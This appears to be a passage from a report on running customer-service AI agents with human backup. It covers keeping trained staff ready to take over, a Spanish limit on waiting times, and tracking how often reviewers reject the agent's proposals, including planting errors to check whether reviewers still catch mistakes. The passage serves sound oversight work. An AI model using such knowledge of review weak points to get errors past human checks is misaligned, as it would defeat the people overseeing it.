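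Few firms would pay that for people to sit idle. The cost is much lower if the ten normally do other useful work, such as audits or complicated complaints, and return to the queue when needed. People in the new roles in Gartner's survey could provide this backup, but only if they keep their system access and get enough practice to handle ordinary contacts. A firm can test whether they are ready by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet day. Spain's three-minute limit on waiting for a person may also set a rough minimum for how many people firms there must keep available.

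### Tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent

The easiest remedy is to record how often reviewers reject what the agent proposes, but this rate is easy to misread. Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of requests, and reviewers catch half of those mistakes but also reject 1% of the correct requests. They will then reject about 2% of all requests. A drop to 1% could mean that the agent has stopped making mistakes, or that reviewers have stopped catching them and are rejecting only correct requests.

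A firm can tell these apart by planting errors, because the catch rate falls only if the reviewers have got worse. Comparing reviewers also helps if the firm assigns requests at random. If one person rejects 40 out of 2,000 requests and a colleague rejects 4 out of 2,000, luck can't explain the gap. A third person should then check a sample from each, since the first reviewer may be catching real mistakes or turning away good work.
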